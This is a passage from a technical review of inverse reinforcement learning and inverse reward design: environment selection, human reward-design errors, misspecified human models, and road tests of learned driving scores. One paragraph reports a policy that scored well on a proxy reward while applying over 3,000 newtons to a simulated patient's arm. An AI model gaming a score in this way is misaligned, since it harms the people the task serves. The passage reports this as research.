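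A learner that can set any task needs very few demonstrations to determine the rewards. It builds a world where the person, from any state, can either stay put for ever or move to a reference state worth zero. It then adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and watches what she does. If it adds −0.3 to a state and she stays there, the state's underlying reward must be at least 0.3. The next task tests the middle of the remaining range, and so on, for all the states at once. If the rewards are known to lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine every one of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. Nobody can rebuild a real workplace this way, and Amin, Jiang and Singh acknowledge that letting the learner set any task is a strong assumption.

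In their other setting, the tasks arrive in any order, possibly from an adversary. The learner proposes a policy for each one, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short of the best by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains the true reward and acts on the reward at its centre. A mistake shows that the true reward lies on one side of a cut through the centre, so the learner discards the other half and wraps the rest in a new, smaller ellipsoid. The volume shrinks by a minimum factor each time, and rewards very close to the true one always survive, so the mistakes have to stop. With $d$ unknown weights, their number is at most

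$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes. Amin, Jiang and Singh also prove that an adversary can force any learner to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $d$.

This guarantee limits the number of mistakes but doesn't ensure that the learner ever finds the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes and learns nothing else. Mistakes can also happen at any time and be of any size, so a robot could drive into lava in its tenth year of service without exceeding the bound.

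A person who demonstrates a single trajectory instead of a whole policy has to start from the state where the agent went wrong, because she might never reach that state if she started again from the beginning.

### Choosing the environment where the current guess could do worst

Real learners usually have a limited choice of environments. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by regret. After each demonstration, the learner has a posterior over rewards, and it asks for the next demonstration in the environment $T$ that solves

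$$\max_{T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right]$$

Here $V^*_{R,T}$ is the best possible score in environment $T$ under a candidate reward $R$, and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the score of policy $\pi$ there under the same reward. The policy with the lowest average loss over the candidates is the best policy for the average reward. So the learner finds that policy in each environment and picks the environment where the policy's average loss is largest.

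Suppose the learner thinks the expert at the lever station is equally likely to care about site A or lever a. With the original wiring, pulling lever a is best either way, so the expected loss is zero. With the wiring swapped, each lever loses 2 points per trip under one of the two explanations, so the expected loss is 1 point per trip. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration at the rewired station. If the levers were jammed, the expected loss would again be zero, so the learner would not ask there.

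He and Dragan's method for reward designers selects the environment that most reduces uncertainty about the reward, whereas the regret rule ignores uncertainty that would never affect behaviour. If the expected loss is zero in every available environment, the average reward function is guaranteed to produce the best behaviour in all of them.

The learner could move the obstacles in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes it chose itself, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that always used the same maze found only the nearest goal, since the expert had no reason to go to the others. Random mazes also failed to reveal all three goals, and in a second version of the task they still failed after eight mazes.

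For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, with one reward shared by all environments and a separate shaping term for each. They tested it on a continuous maze and on three simulated robots, varying the robots' gravity and body parts. The methods that used several environments were given demonstrations from five of 20 available environments (ten for the maze), and every method had 50 demonstrations in total. The table gives scores in ten new environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. RIME learns a single policy from demonstrations in several environments, without inferring a reward.

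| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward learned in randomly picked environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| RIME | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| GAIL, one environment | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Plain copying, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

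Learning in chosen environments beat learning in a single environment on every task. Chosen environments did better than randomly picked ones on the maze and Swimmer and slightly worse on the other two tasks, but with standard errors of up to 13 points, none of these differences is conclusive. On the robots, much of the benefit seems to come from using several environments, however they are picked.

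In the continuous maze experiment, collecting more demonstrations in the original maze hardly improved the learned reward. When the learner instead chose a new maze after every five demonstrations, its score in the available mazes rose to about 65 after 25 demonstrations and then levelled off.

### Choosing the environment with the most left to reveal

Villin and colleagues return to information gain and add a guarantee. For each available dynamics $P$, they compute a matrix $\mathcal H_P$ that measures how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in each part of the reward. Adding up these matrices over the demonstrations so far gives $\mathcal H_k$, the information already collected. The gain from another demonstration under $P$ is

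$$g_k(P) = \left\| \mathcal H_k^{-1/2}\, \mathcal H_P\, \mathcal H_k^{-1/2} \right\|$$

which is large when $P$ is informative about the parts of the reward that the learner knows least about. Suppose one environment gives 4 units of information about levers and none about sites, and another gives 1 unit about each. After three demonstrations in the first and one in the second, the totals are 13 for levers and 1 for sites. Another demonstration in the first environment would add 31% to what the learner knows about levers. One in the second would double what it knows about sites, so the learner picks the second.

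How informative an environment is depends on the reward, which the learner doesn't know yet. The method therefore starts with a warm-up that takes the environments in turn, and only then begins to choose by information gain. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in any environment $P$, leaving out constants and logarithms, is at most about

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m} + g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2$$

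after $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations. $d_U$ is the number of independent parts of the reward that the available environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a similar count adjusted for noise. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the first term. The number of available environments doesn't appear, so adding a hundred redundant ones lengthens the warm-up but does no lasting harm. The matching guarantee for taking the environments in turn throughout does get worse with every redundant environment.

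More demonstrations cannot reduce the second term. $B_\theta$ is the largest size the reward may have, and $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much the best behaviour in $P$ depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. If lever a leads to site A at every available station, visiting the stations more often or choosing better among them does not help, and somebody has to build a different station.

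The guarantee takes effect only after a warm-up far longer than the experiments could include. Each demonstration had 100 steps and the budget was 100 demonstrations. With those settings, the published condition for ending the warm-up can't hold until after more than ten million demonstrations. Villin and colleagues describe the requirement as conservative and instead gave the warm-up a third of the budget. In their most varied sets of environments, this raised the final loss by roughly 15% compared with no warm-up, and taking the environments in turn throughout roughly tripled it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version that works best in practice, which has no warm-up.

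### Results on random problems, and the case for copying

The main experiment used random decision problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available dynamics. Villin and colleagues controlled how much the dynamics differed using the angles that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour introduced to predict transfer. When all ten dynamics revealed the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well. The table covers two kinds of sets with more varied dynamics. In the "uniformly diverse" sets, the angle averaged only about 2°, although the search that built them aimed for 45°. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, it averaged about 33°, and some dynamics were much more isolated than others. Each figure in the table is the largest loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

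| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Information gain after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design (largest regret) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| All environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| RIME | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Plain copying, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

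In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the information-gain rule took most of its demonstrations from the dynamics that transferred well to the others and from the single most isolated one. In the uniformly diverse sets, it behaved much like taking turns, and its advantage was small.

Copying, also called *behavioural cloning*, means training a policy to take the actions the expert took in each state. When both methods learned from the same single environment, copying scored higher than the learned reward on unseen dynamics in both kinds of set, 18.2 to 15.1 and 24.4 to 20.0, with standard errors below 0.2. This is surprising because the usual reason for learning a reward is that it should transfer better than copied behaviour.

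The lever station shows how this can happen. One reward that fits the expert's behavior there makes a robot wait forever at any station that allows waiting. With the same wiring, a robot that copies the expert keeps pulling lever a and earns a point per trip. Unlike copying, planning lets the robot exploit whatever the demonstrations left undetermined.

Something similar probably happened in the random problems. Their true rewards depend on the state and the action and don't change with the dynamics, so an action that gave the expert a high immediate reward still does. A copied policy keeps that benefit, although it doesn't account for where the action now leads. The learned reward function gets some of the immediate rewards wrong, because demonstrations from one environment aren't enough to separate them from the value of where the action used to lead.

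If the robot stays in the environment where the expert demonstrated, theory gives little reason to learn a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the mismatch between the learner's behaviour and the expert's shrinks like $d/n$ when the dynamics are deterministic and the reward is linear, where $d$ is the number of reward weights and $n$ the number of demonstrations. Copying the expert directly achieves the same rate with a comparable class of policies. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) adds that copying takes less computation and needs no model of the dynamics. The reason to learn a reward is that a planner can use it to find a new policy when the dynamics change, but this works only as far as the demonstrations determine the reward.

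Copying can also do better than learning a reward when the dynamics change. On Swimmer, plain copying scored 130 and the best learned reward scored 69, and Kleine Buening and colleagues found the copied policies extremely robust to changes in gravity and body shape. If the same movements still work well after the change, the robot gains nothing by planning again, and errors in the learned reward can only hurt it.

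Demonstrations from several environments favor learning a reward over copying the expert, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the environments. In the uniformly diverse sets, taking the environments in turn cut the loss to 3.2, about a fifth of the loss from copying. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the loss was 19.6, barely better than copying one expert in one environment, and learning a reward had a clear advantage only when the environments were chosen well. RIME also had demonstrations from several environments, but it has to use one policy everywhere, and in those sets it did no better than a reward learned in a single environment.

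All of these losses are small, only hundredths of a point. If the experimenters scaled the rewards to the largest size they allowed, an agent acting at random would collect about 9 points in a run, and the difference of about 0.04 points between copying and the single-environment reward would be about half a percent of that. The ranking is reliable, but this experiment doesn't show that the choice of method would matter much in practice.

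### What an unsolvable maze reveals

Villin and colleagues also used 7 × 7 mazes with three goals of different value, where the agent earned reward by waiting on a goal. Each set had 100 mazes, from nearly empty ones to ones in which walls cut off every goal. The information-gain rule without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The researchers measured these losses on the same 100 mazes, so the result is about efficiency, not transfer to new mazes.

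The rule often chose mazes that nobody could solve, which can show the learner whether ordinary cells are equally good. Suppose walls confine the expert to two cells, and she chooses which to occupy at every step. If the cells are equally good, she picks each half the time. If one is worth 0.1 more per step, an expert as consistent as the simulated one picks it 88% of the time. Ten steps split evenly between the cells are therefore about 77 times as likely if the cells are equally good. In a solvable maze, she would have spent those steps walking to a goal and waiting there, and the learner would have found out little about the ordinary cells. Knowing that ordinary cells are all worth the same matters in other mazes, where a small error in the value of one could make the robot stop short of a goal.

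Random behaviour is informative about an expert's goals only if her actions could have led to different results. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a grid with a "jail" cell that no action could leave. An expert in jail acts at random regardless of her goals, because every action has the same result. One earlier selection rule, which looked for starting points where the expert's actions were hard to predict, selected only the jail. Bajgar and colleagues instead choose starting points by expected information gain, which is zero in the jail. Their rule outperformed random choice and the other rules they tried in two kinds of small grid world, though it chose only the starting position, not the dynamics.

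Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that unsolvable mazes give no information, and they considered it an advantage of their regret rule that it tends to avoid such mazes. Their claim is true of a jail, and of one environment in their own tests where the agent couldn't move. It is too strong for a maze that blocks the goals but leaves the agent room to wander, because their simulated expert also chose evenly between equally good actions.

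### Small worlds and cooperative experts

The worlds in Villin and colleagues' experiments have at most 49 states, and the learner knows the exact dynamics of every available environment. The rewards are linear, which is no restriction here because each state-action pair has its own weight. A 7 × 7 maze needs 245 weights, and a robot with a camera would need an unmanageable number. Villin and colleagues suggest using a neural network to learn a short list of features, but they have not tested this. Kleine Buening and colleagues used continuous tasks, which are closer to real robots. They found the underlying inference unstable on these tasks, and a run with five chosen environments took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

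A simulated expert gave every demonstration. In the work of Villin and colleagues, this expert follows the maximum-entropy rule exactly, and the learner knows how consistent the expert is. They extend their guarantee to a slightly mistaken expert, and show that the expert's shortfall then carries over to the learner, however many demonstrations the expert gives. With the settings of the experiments, the extension allows the reward the expert acts on to differ from the true one by only about five millionths of the largest reward allowed. Overestimating the expert's consistency by 10% would normally exceed that limit.

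The use of unsolvable mazes depends on this model of the expert more than any of the method's other choices do. A simulated expert who can't reach a goal wanders evenly over the cells for 100 steps, and the learner infers that all the cells are worth the same. A person would more likely test the walls, stand still or ask what to do. If she stood still and the learner treated that as a choice, it would infer that she liked that cell.

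## How people design rewards, and what follows if the model of them is wrong

Inverse reward design treats a designer's mistakes as random. Studies of people writing reward functions show random mistakes, but also habits that lead many designers to err in the same way.

### Thirty designers and a hungry creature

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design rewards this way for a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's creature experiment. The creature can't eat while thirsty, and the goal is for it to spend as few steps as possible hungry. In their version, it has 200 steps and a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each one.

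Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They had an hour, and those with the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus. Most were doctoral students (17) or advanced undergraduates (7), so they had training in the field, but most were not experienced engineers.

The food and water moved to new random corners each time a participant trained an agent, and the reward had to work wherever they were. The right behaviour was optimal under 83% of the final rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

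One participant's reward gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. Staying beside the water therefore earns up to 0.5 points a step. On the smaller grid, water and food in neighbouring corners can be three steps apart, and a creature that goes back and forth between them then earns roughly 0.62 a step. In opposite corners, they can be nine steps apart. The creature then often gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back, so going back and forth earns only about 0.39, and the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

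Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, because the reward was reliable in only some of the layouts it was meant for. Four of the 12 possible layouts put food and water in opposite corners, so a participant who trained an agent on her final reward only once had a two-in-three chance of not seeing how it worked in any of those four.

### Errors that point the same way

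The participants' reasoning fits the designer model less well. While thinking aloud, 83% of them set the four rewards by ranking how good each situation was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards over time. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both was worst. This participant chose rewards of 1, 0.3, −0.35 and −1, for which the best policy is to drink for ever.

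Inverse reward design would be badly wrong about what this person wants. Suppose a good reward keeps the creature fed for 80 steps, and each of those steps is worth a point to her. The reward she wrote leads to no fed steps. Even with $\beta$ as low as 0.1, she is about 3,000 times less likely under the model to write that reward than the good one, so the robot would infer that she cares about thirst.

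Yet her ranking makes sense as a description of the creature's prospects. A hungry creature that isn't thirsty can walk to a meal, whereas one that has just eaten but is thirsty must find water before it can eat again. Inverse reward design looks only at behaviour, so it discards this information. Booth and colleagues suggest extending the method with a model of such systematic errors. They note that earlier work found the same short-sighted habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback.

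### Rewards that fit one learning algorithm

A model of the designer also needs to account for the kind of agent she had in mind. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions under different learning rates and discount factors, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings from different settings barely correlated (0.04 to 0.12). When they compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by participants, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, the agent was not hungry for 232,055 of a possible million steps under one algorithm and 107 under another. Random variation in training also lowers such correlations, but the most extreme differences persisted when the researchers retrained the agents many more times.

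Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final one (about four more non-hungry steps per 200-step episode) under at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose definition of overfitting, since the better result could come from an algorithm the participant wasn't using.

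Inverse reward design has trouble even when a designer sensibly matches her reward to her learning algorithm. If the robot assumes a perfect planner, but the designer was watching a half-trained learner, the robot infers that she wanted behaviour she never saw. The robot could use her actual algorithm as its agent model, but training one agent in this small task took 3 to 11 minutes, so training one for each of 1,000 sampled proxies would take 50 to 183 hours on one machine.

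### Checking a reward before using it

A designer could catch some of these errors by checking whether her reward ranks whole courses of action as a person would. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) measures this agreement with the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

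In their example, a car's reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked higher. These four options form six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches most people's on five and differs on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

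In one study, 11 practitioners compared pairs of ready-made rewards for a hungry creature and chose which would train the better agent. Participants could also see an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They chose correctly 65% of the time without a score for how well each reward agreed with that ranking, and 93% with it. The score also lowered their rating of the mental workload from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale. But the expert's ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so the score reflected agreement with the true objective, with no human error. The study also didn't count the time an expert would need to produce a ranking.

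*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tests the score on people who set reward weights from scratch. The task was a simulated lunar lander with eight weights, and one of the paper's authors served as the expert, judging pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the rewards of the six practitioners who saw the score landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the five who didn't (p = 0.042). The groups are very small, and the second group's figures are what would result if one person's agents always landed on the pad and the other four's never did. Participants in both groups still adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average.

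The same paper therefore trains a reward directly on the expert's comparisons. The standard method uses the exponential choice rule from the designer model, so a comparison that strongly contradicts the current reward keeps pulling on the weights at full strength. The new method, *Soft-TAC*, shrinks that pull toward zero as the contradiction grows. On the lander, it reached 70% against 50% for the standard method, a difference that could easily be chance. In time trials in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the new method's agents were about 7 seconds a lap faster. Ignoring a comparison that doesn't fit the reward is right if the expert made a mistake, but wrong if that comparison is the only sign that the reward lacks a feature, such as lava.

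Language models now write many rewards, and in one respect they fit the designer model better than people do. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems that propose rewards, train a policy on each and revise the best one. Most of them keep the reward whose policy scored highest, so they choose by behaviour, as the designer model assumes. But the score comes from a benchmark or from another model watching video, so inference from that choice can recover only what the score measures. In one simulation, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point.

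The searches also found better policies without getting closer to the benchmark's own reward. On a distance scale where 0 means the two rewards have the same optimal policies and random rewards scored about 0.65, three of four systems stayed near 0.2 over five rounds on a set of manipulation tasks. A reward's distance from the benchmark's reward predicted almost nothing about how well its policy did. As in the courtyard example, the weights a search happens to stop at are poor evidence about other environments.

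### Reading a careless reward as an exact one

Even if a designer's errors are random, the robot has to know how common they are. In the earlier example, route A crosses four cells of dirt, and route B crosses one of dirt and two of grass. The designer's true weights are −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, so A is better by 3 points. She is careless, with a $\beta$ of 0.2, so she has a 35% chance of writing a proxy that leads to B, and in this example she writes one.

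The robot starts with two equally likely candidates, her true weights and an alternative that gives −1 to both terrains. In the next courtyard, it plans with the average weights and chooses either a shortcut over one cell of dirt and six of grass or a detour over ten cells of dirt. The last column shows the average change in the log odds of her true weights from each further proxy she writes for maps like the first.

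| $\beta$ the robot assumes | Probability of the true weights | Route taken next | Regret | Average change per further proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (correct) | 39% | Detour | 0 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 6% | Shortcut | 9 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | Shortcut | 9 | −2.1 |

At $\beta = 5$, the robot treats one carelessly designed reward as almost conclusive evidence that grass is no worse than dirt. Cautious planning wouldn't help, because a sample of 100 candidates from the resulting posterior has about a 0.003% chance of containing the true weights.

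The last column is more worrying because more evidence makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer. At $\beta = 5$, each proxy that leads to B counts about three times as heavily against the true weights as each proxy that leads to A counts for them, and the designer writes proxies that lead to B about a third of the time. Her random errors average out only if the robot's $\beta$ is close enough to hers.

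### Assuming she tested more than she did

The robot can have the right $\beta$ and still be wrong about which environments the designer considered. Suppose the records say she tested her reward on the map with routes C (two cells of dirt and one of lava) and D (seven cells of dirt), but she never saw that map. Her proxy gives lava a weight of zero and leads to C. With $\beta = 1$, a designer whose true weight for lava was −10 would write such a proxy less than 1% of the time. The robot therefore takes the zero weight as evidence that lava is safe, and lowers its probability that lava is harmful from one half to 0.7%.

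The opposite mistake does much less harm. If she did test the map but the records leave it out, the robot keeps the probability at one half and is more cautious than it needs to be. An engineer who is unsure should therefore list only the environments she certainly tested. For the hungry creature, an engineer might naturally assume that each participant had all 12 layouts in mind. The robot would then treat the reward that keeps the creature at the water as evidence that its designer wanted this whenever the food was far away.

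*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies a related mistake, where the robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that thinks she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

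They simulated such mistakes for demonstrations in four grid worlds. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot's beliefs often didn't shift enough to change its route. But the average regret was far higher when the person had options the robot didn't know about and the best option was one that only the robot thought was available. In the worst of these cases, the robot sees the person's choice as the worst possible one, so it learns the opposite of what she wants.

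Freedman and colleagues also tried a more natural bias. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, since people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The best of these routes was long and touched lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and had rejected it. As a result, the robot lost 0.666 points in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

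### How much error the inference can absorb

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies whether a nearly correct model of a person is enough to infer a nearly correct reward from demonstrations. Its first result is that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, the person's true behaviour can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and still lead to inferred reward weights whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, and no real habit would differ from the model in that way.

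Their second answer is more hopeful. If the probabilities of actions respond to the reward weights $\theta$ in a suitably regular way, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred and true weights. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ departs from the modelled behaviour $\tilde\pi$, and $c$ measures how sharply behaviour responds to the weights. If a person takes an action 60% of the time but the model predicts 53%, the divergence is about 0.01. With $c = 0.5$, the average squared error is then at most 0.04, so the weights are typically off by no more than about 0.2.

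Under the regularity condition, once an action starts to become less likely as a weight rises, it can't become more likely again as the weight rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where the condition fails. But small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the learned reward in grid worlds and a lunar lander, either with simulated biases such as short-sightedness or with real human demonstrations.

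This is encouraging for gradual improvements to the model, but it doesn't cover the weights that matter most to inverse reward design. If no training behaviour depends on the lava weight, $c$ is zero and the formula sets no limit on the error. Hong and colleagues deliberately exclude this kind of ambiguity by assuming that the data determine the reward. They also bound the error in the weights rather than the regret, because a small error in the weights can cause a large loss in some environments. The participant whose reward keeps the creature drinking is far from the designer model, so even a valid bound would be very loose for her.

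### Learning what people are like

A better model of the person is the obvious remedy, but we can't learn both that model and the reward from the same behaviour alone. The participant may be good at designing rewards and want the creature to drink, or be bad at it and want the creature to eat. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate such explanations in general, even with a preference for simple ones.

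Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to map behaviour directly to rewards, without any model of how people choose. The network learns from examples where the true reward is known. In simulated tasks where a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it, the demonstrator only reached towards the goal. A policy trained on the reward the network inferred still covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

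The method needs a lot of data. Training used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. With another kind of misleading demonstration, performance on the same task fell from 78% to 2% when the data was cut to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. The demonstrations also have to show the same kind of behaviour in training and in use, and all the demonstrators here were programs. Where the labelled states didn't cover the places a policy could reach, the inferred reward sometimes had loopholes the policy could exploit, so lava that is missing from the labels is still a problem. Applying the method to reward design would require proxy rewards that people wrote for tasks with a known true reward. The study by Booth and colleagues produced 30 final rewards of this kind, all for one task.

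An easier option is to replace the choice rule with one that fits people better. When people compare two clips, the usual model assumes that they prefer the one with more total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a clip of a car speeding at a wall and another of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total because it ends before the crash. The paper's alternative scores a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, so it ranks the escape higher. This model predicted real people's choices better in a grid world, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. However, it assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well.

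Lowering $\beta$ requires no data about people, but it makes evidence from a careful designer less useful. Suppose she always writes a proxy that leads to route A. At $\beta = 5$, her proxy for one map gives odds of about 149 to 1 in favour of her true weights. At $\beta = 0.2$, she would need to write proxies for nine such maps to reach odds of 20 to 1.

A low $\beta$ also helps little when the designer keeps making the same mistake. Suppose she always writes a proxy that leads to route B. At $\beta = 0.2$, her true weights have a probability of 39% after one proxy, but only 1.2% after ten.

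## Evidence from physical robots, vehicles and deployed systems

Most of the results so far come from simulations, where researchers can choose the true reward and measure how much of it the robot loses. The table lists the main studies of methods that interpret a designer's reward in light of the environments she considered.

| Study | Setting | Who supplied the rewards or answers | How the researchers judged the robot |
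|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Grid worlds | The researchers, partly at random | Share of runs that touched lava |
| Mindermann and colleagues | Simulated flight shopping, grid world | A simulated designer | Regret |
| Ratner and colleagues | Grid world, simulated arm | Online workers | Regret against a hidden reward |
| He and Dragan | Simulated lane merge | A simulated designer, then 14 robotics experts | Regret, then counts of rule violations |
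| Liampas | Grid worlds | A simulated person | Regret |

None of these studies used a physical robot. Ratner and colleagues had participants set the weights for a simulated arm, although they describe the experiment as "a real robot task". There seems to be no published test of inverse reward design on hardware or in a product that people use.

The closest real-world evidence comes from systems that learn a reward from human behaviour, mainly for driving and route planning. These systems can show how well a learned reward works outside a simulator. Because they don't track which parts of the reward the examples leave undetermined, they can't show whether a robot does better by acting cautiously where the reward is uncertain.

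### A driving score learned in Las Vegas

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, Motional's planner for self-driving cars. A hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the lane, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter keeps a trajectory only if the car could follow it for one second and then brake firmly without coming within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead, assuming every other vehicle brakes hard. A neural network scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

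The network is the only learned part. It was trained on 556 hours of expert driving in central Las Vegas, cut into 11-second scenes. Training uses the same exponential choice rule as the designer model. It treats the human driver's trajectory as a choice from the proposed list and adjusts the scores to make that choice more likely.

A human driver's path rarely matches a proposed trajectory exactly, so the researchers excluded any trajectories that might cause a collision and treated the closest remaining one as the driver's choice. Without the exclusion, the simulated collision rate rose from 0.1% to 3.6%, because the network learned from dangerous choices that the driver never made.

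In simulated replays of held-out scenes, the collision rate was 0.3% for the learned score alone and 0.1% with the safety filter. It was 0.5% for a standard car-following formula and 16.1% for holding a constant speed.

The researchers then tested the car on the Las Vegas Strip with a safety driver. Without the filter, it drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the safety driver stepped in twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the rules of the test required it.

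The test differed little from the training data. The car drove in the same city and mostly had to follow its lane at a suitable speed, and the researchers had removed scenes with lane changes from the data. The safety driver had instructions to take over in situations the planner was not built for, such as construction zones, bus stops and encounters with emergency vehicles. This was a sensible way to keep the car within its intended context, but it meant that a person handled the situations least like the training data.

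### What longer road tests found

Three years later, *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four planners over 536 miles on public roads in Las Vegas. Two were DriveIRL with and without its safety filter, now trained on 1,360 hours of data. The third searched through sequences of braking and acceleration for the best one, using a hand-written reward that weighted comfort, speed, following distance and collisions. The fourth, TreeIRL, used the same search to propose 100 trajectories and a learned score to pick the most human-like. All four controlled only the car's speed along its lane.

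The table counts *safety takeovers*, in which the safety driver took control because the car's behaviour seemed unsafe.

| Planner | Front collisions per simulated run | Miles on the road | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 0.05 | 64.3 | 45 | 1.43 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.03 | 87.9 | 13 | 6.76 |
| Search with hand-written reward | 0.04 | 115.8 | 15 | 7.68 |
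| TreeIRL | 0.03 | 268.4 | 15 | 17.89 |

In 2022, DriveIRL without its filter needed two takeovers in 8.8 miles, or one every 4.4 miles, about a third of the later rate. Tomov and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the earlier ones but note that the earlier test was much smaller. At the later rate, the chance of two or fewer takeovers in 8.8 miles would be about 6%, so luck could explain the difference, though the planner had also changed. The 2022 drives were too short to show how safe the car was.

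The learned score helped when there were good trajectories to choose from. Adding it to the search more than doubled the distance between takeovers, and the test team noticed jerky driving once every 13.4 miles instead of once every 2.8. DriveIRL has a similar learned score but did worst of all. Tomov and colleagues explain that most of its proposed trajectories brake or accelerate too much for the situation, and that the filter can remove the few good ones. How well a learned reward works therefore depends on the planner as well as on the examples.

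TreeIRL needed safety takeovers about one-twelfth as often as DriveIRL. Tomov and colleagues describe it as close to two orders of magnitude safer, but that figure applies to failures to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, which caused a takeover every 2.57 miles with DriveIRL and none in 268 miles with TreeIRL. The record of no such takeovers is limited evidence, because a planner that failed once every 90 miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of driving 268 miles without a failure.

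### Learning which routes people prefer

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a route-planning reward learned from 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. The training and test trips came from different dates within the same two-week period. The system that answers route requests then used the learned rewards.

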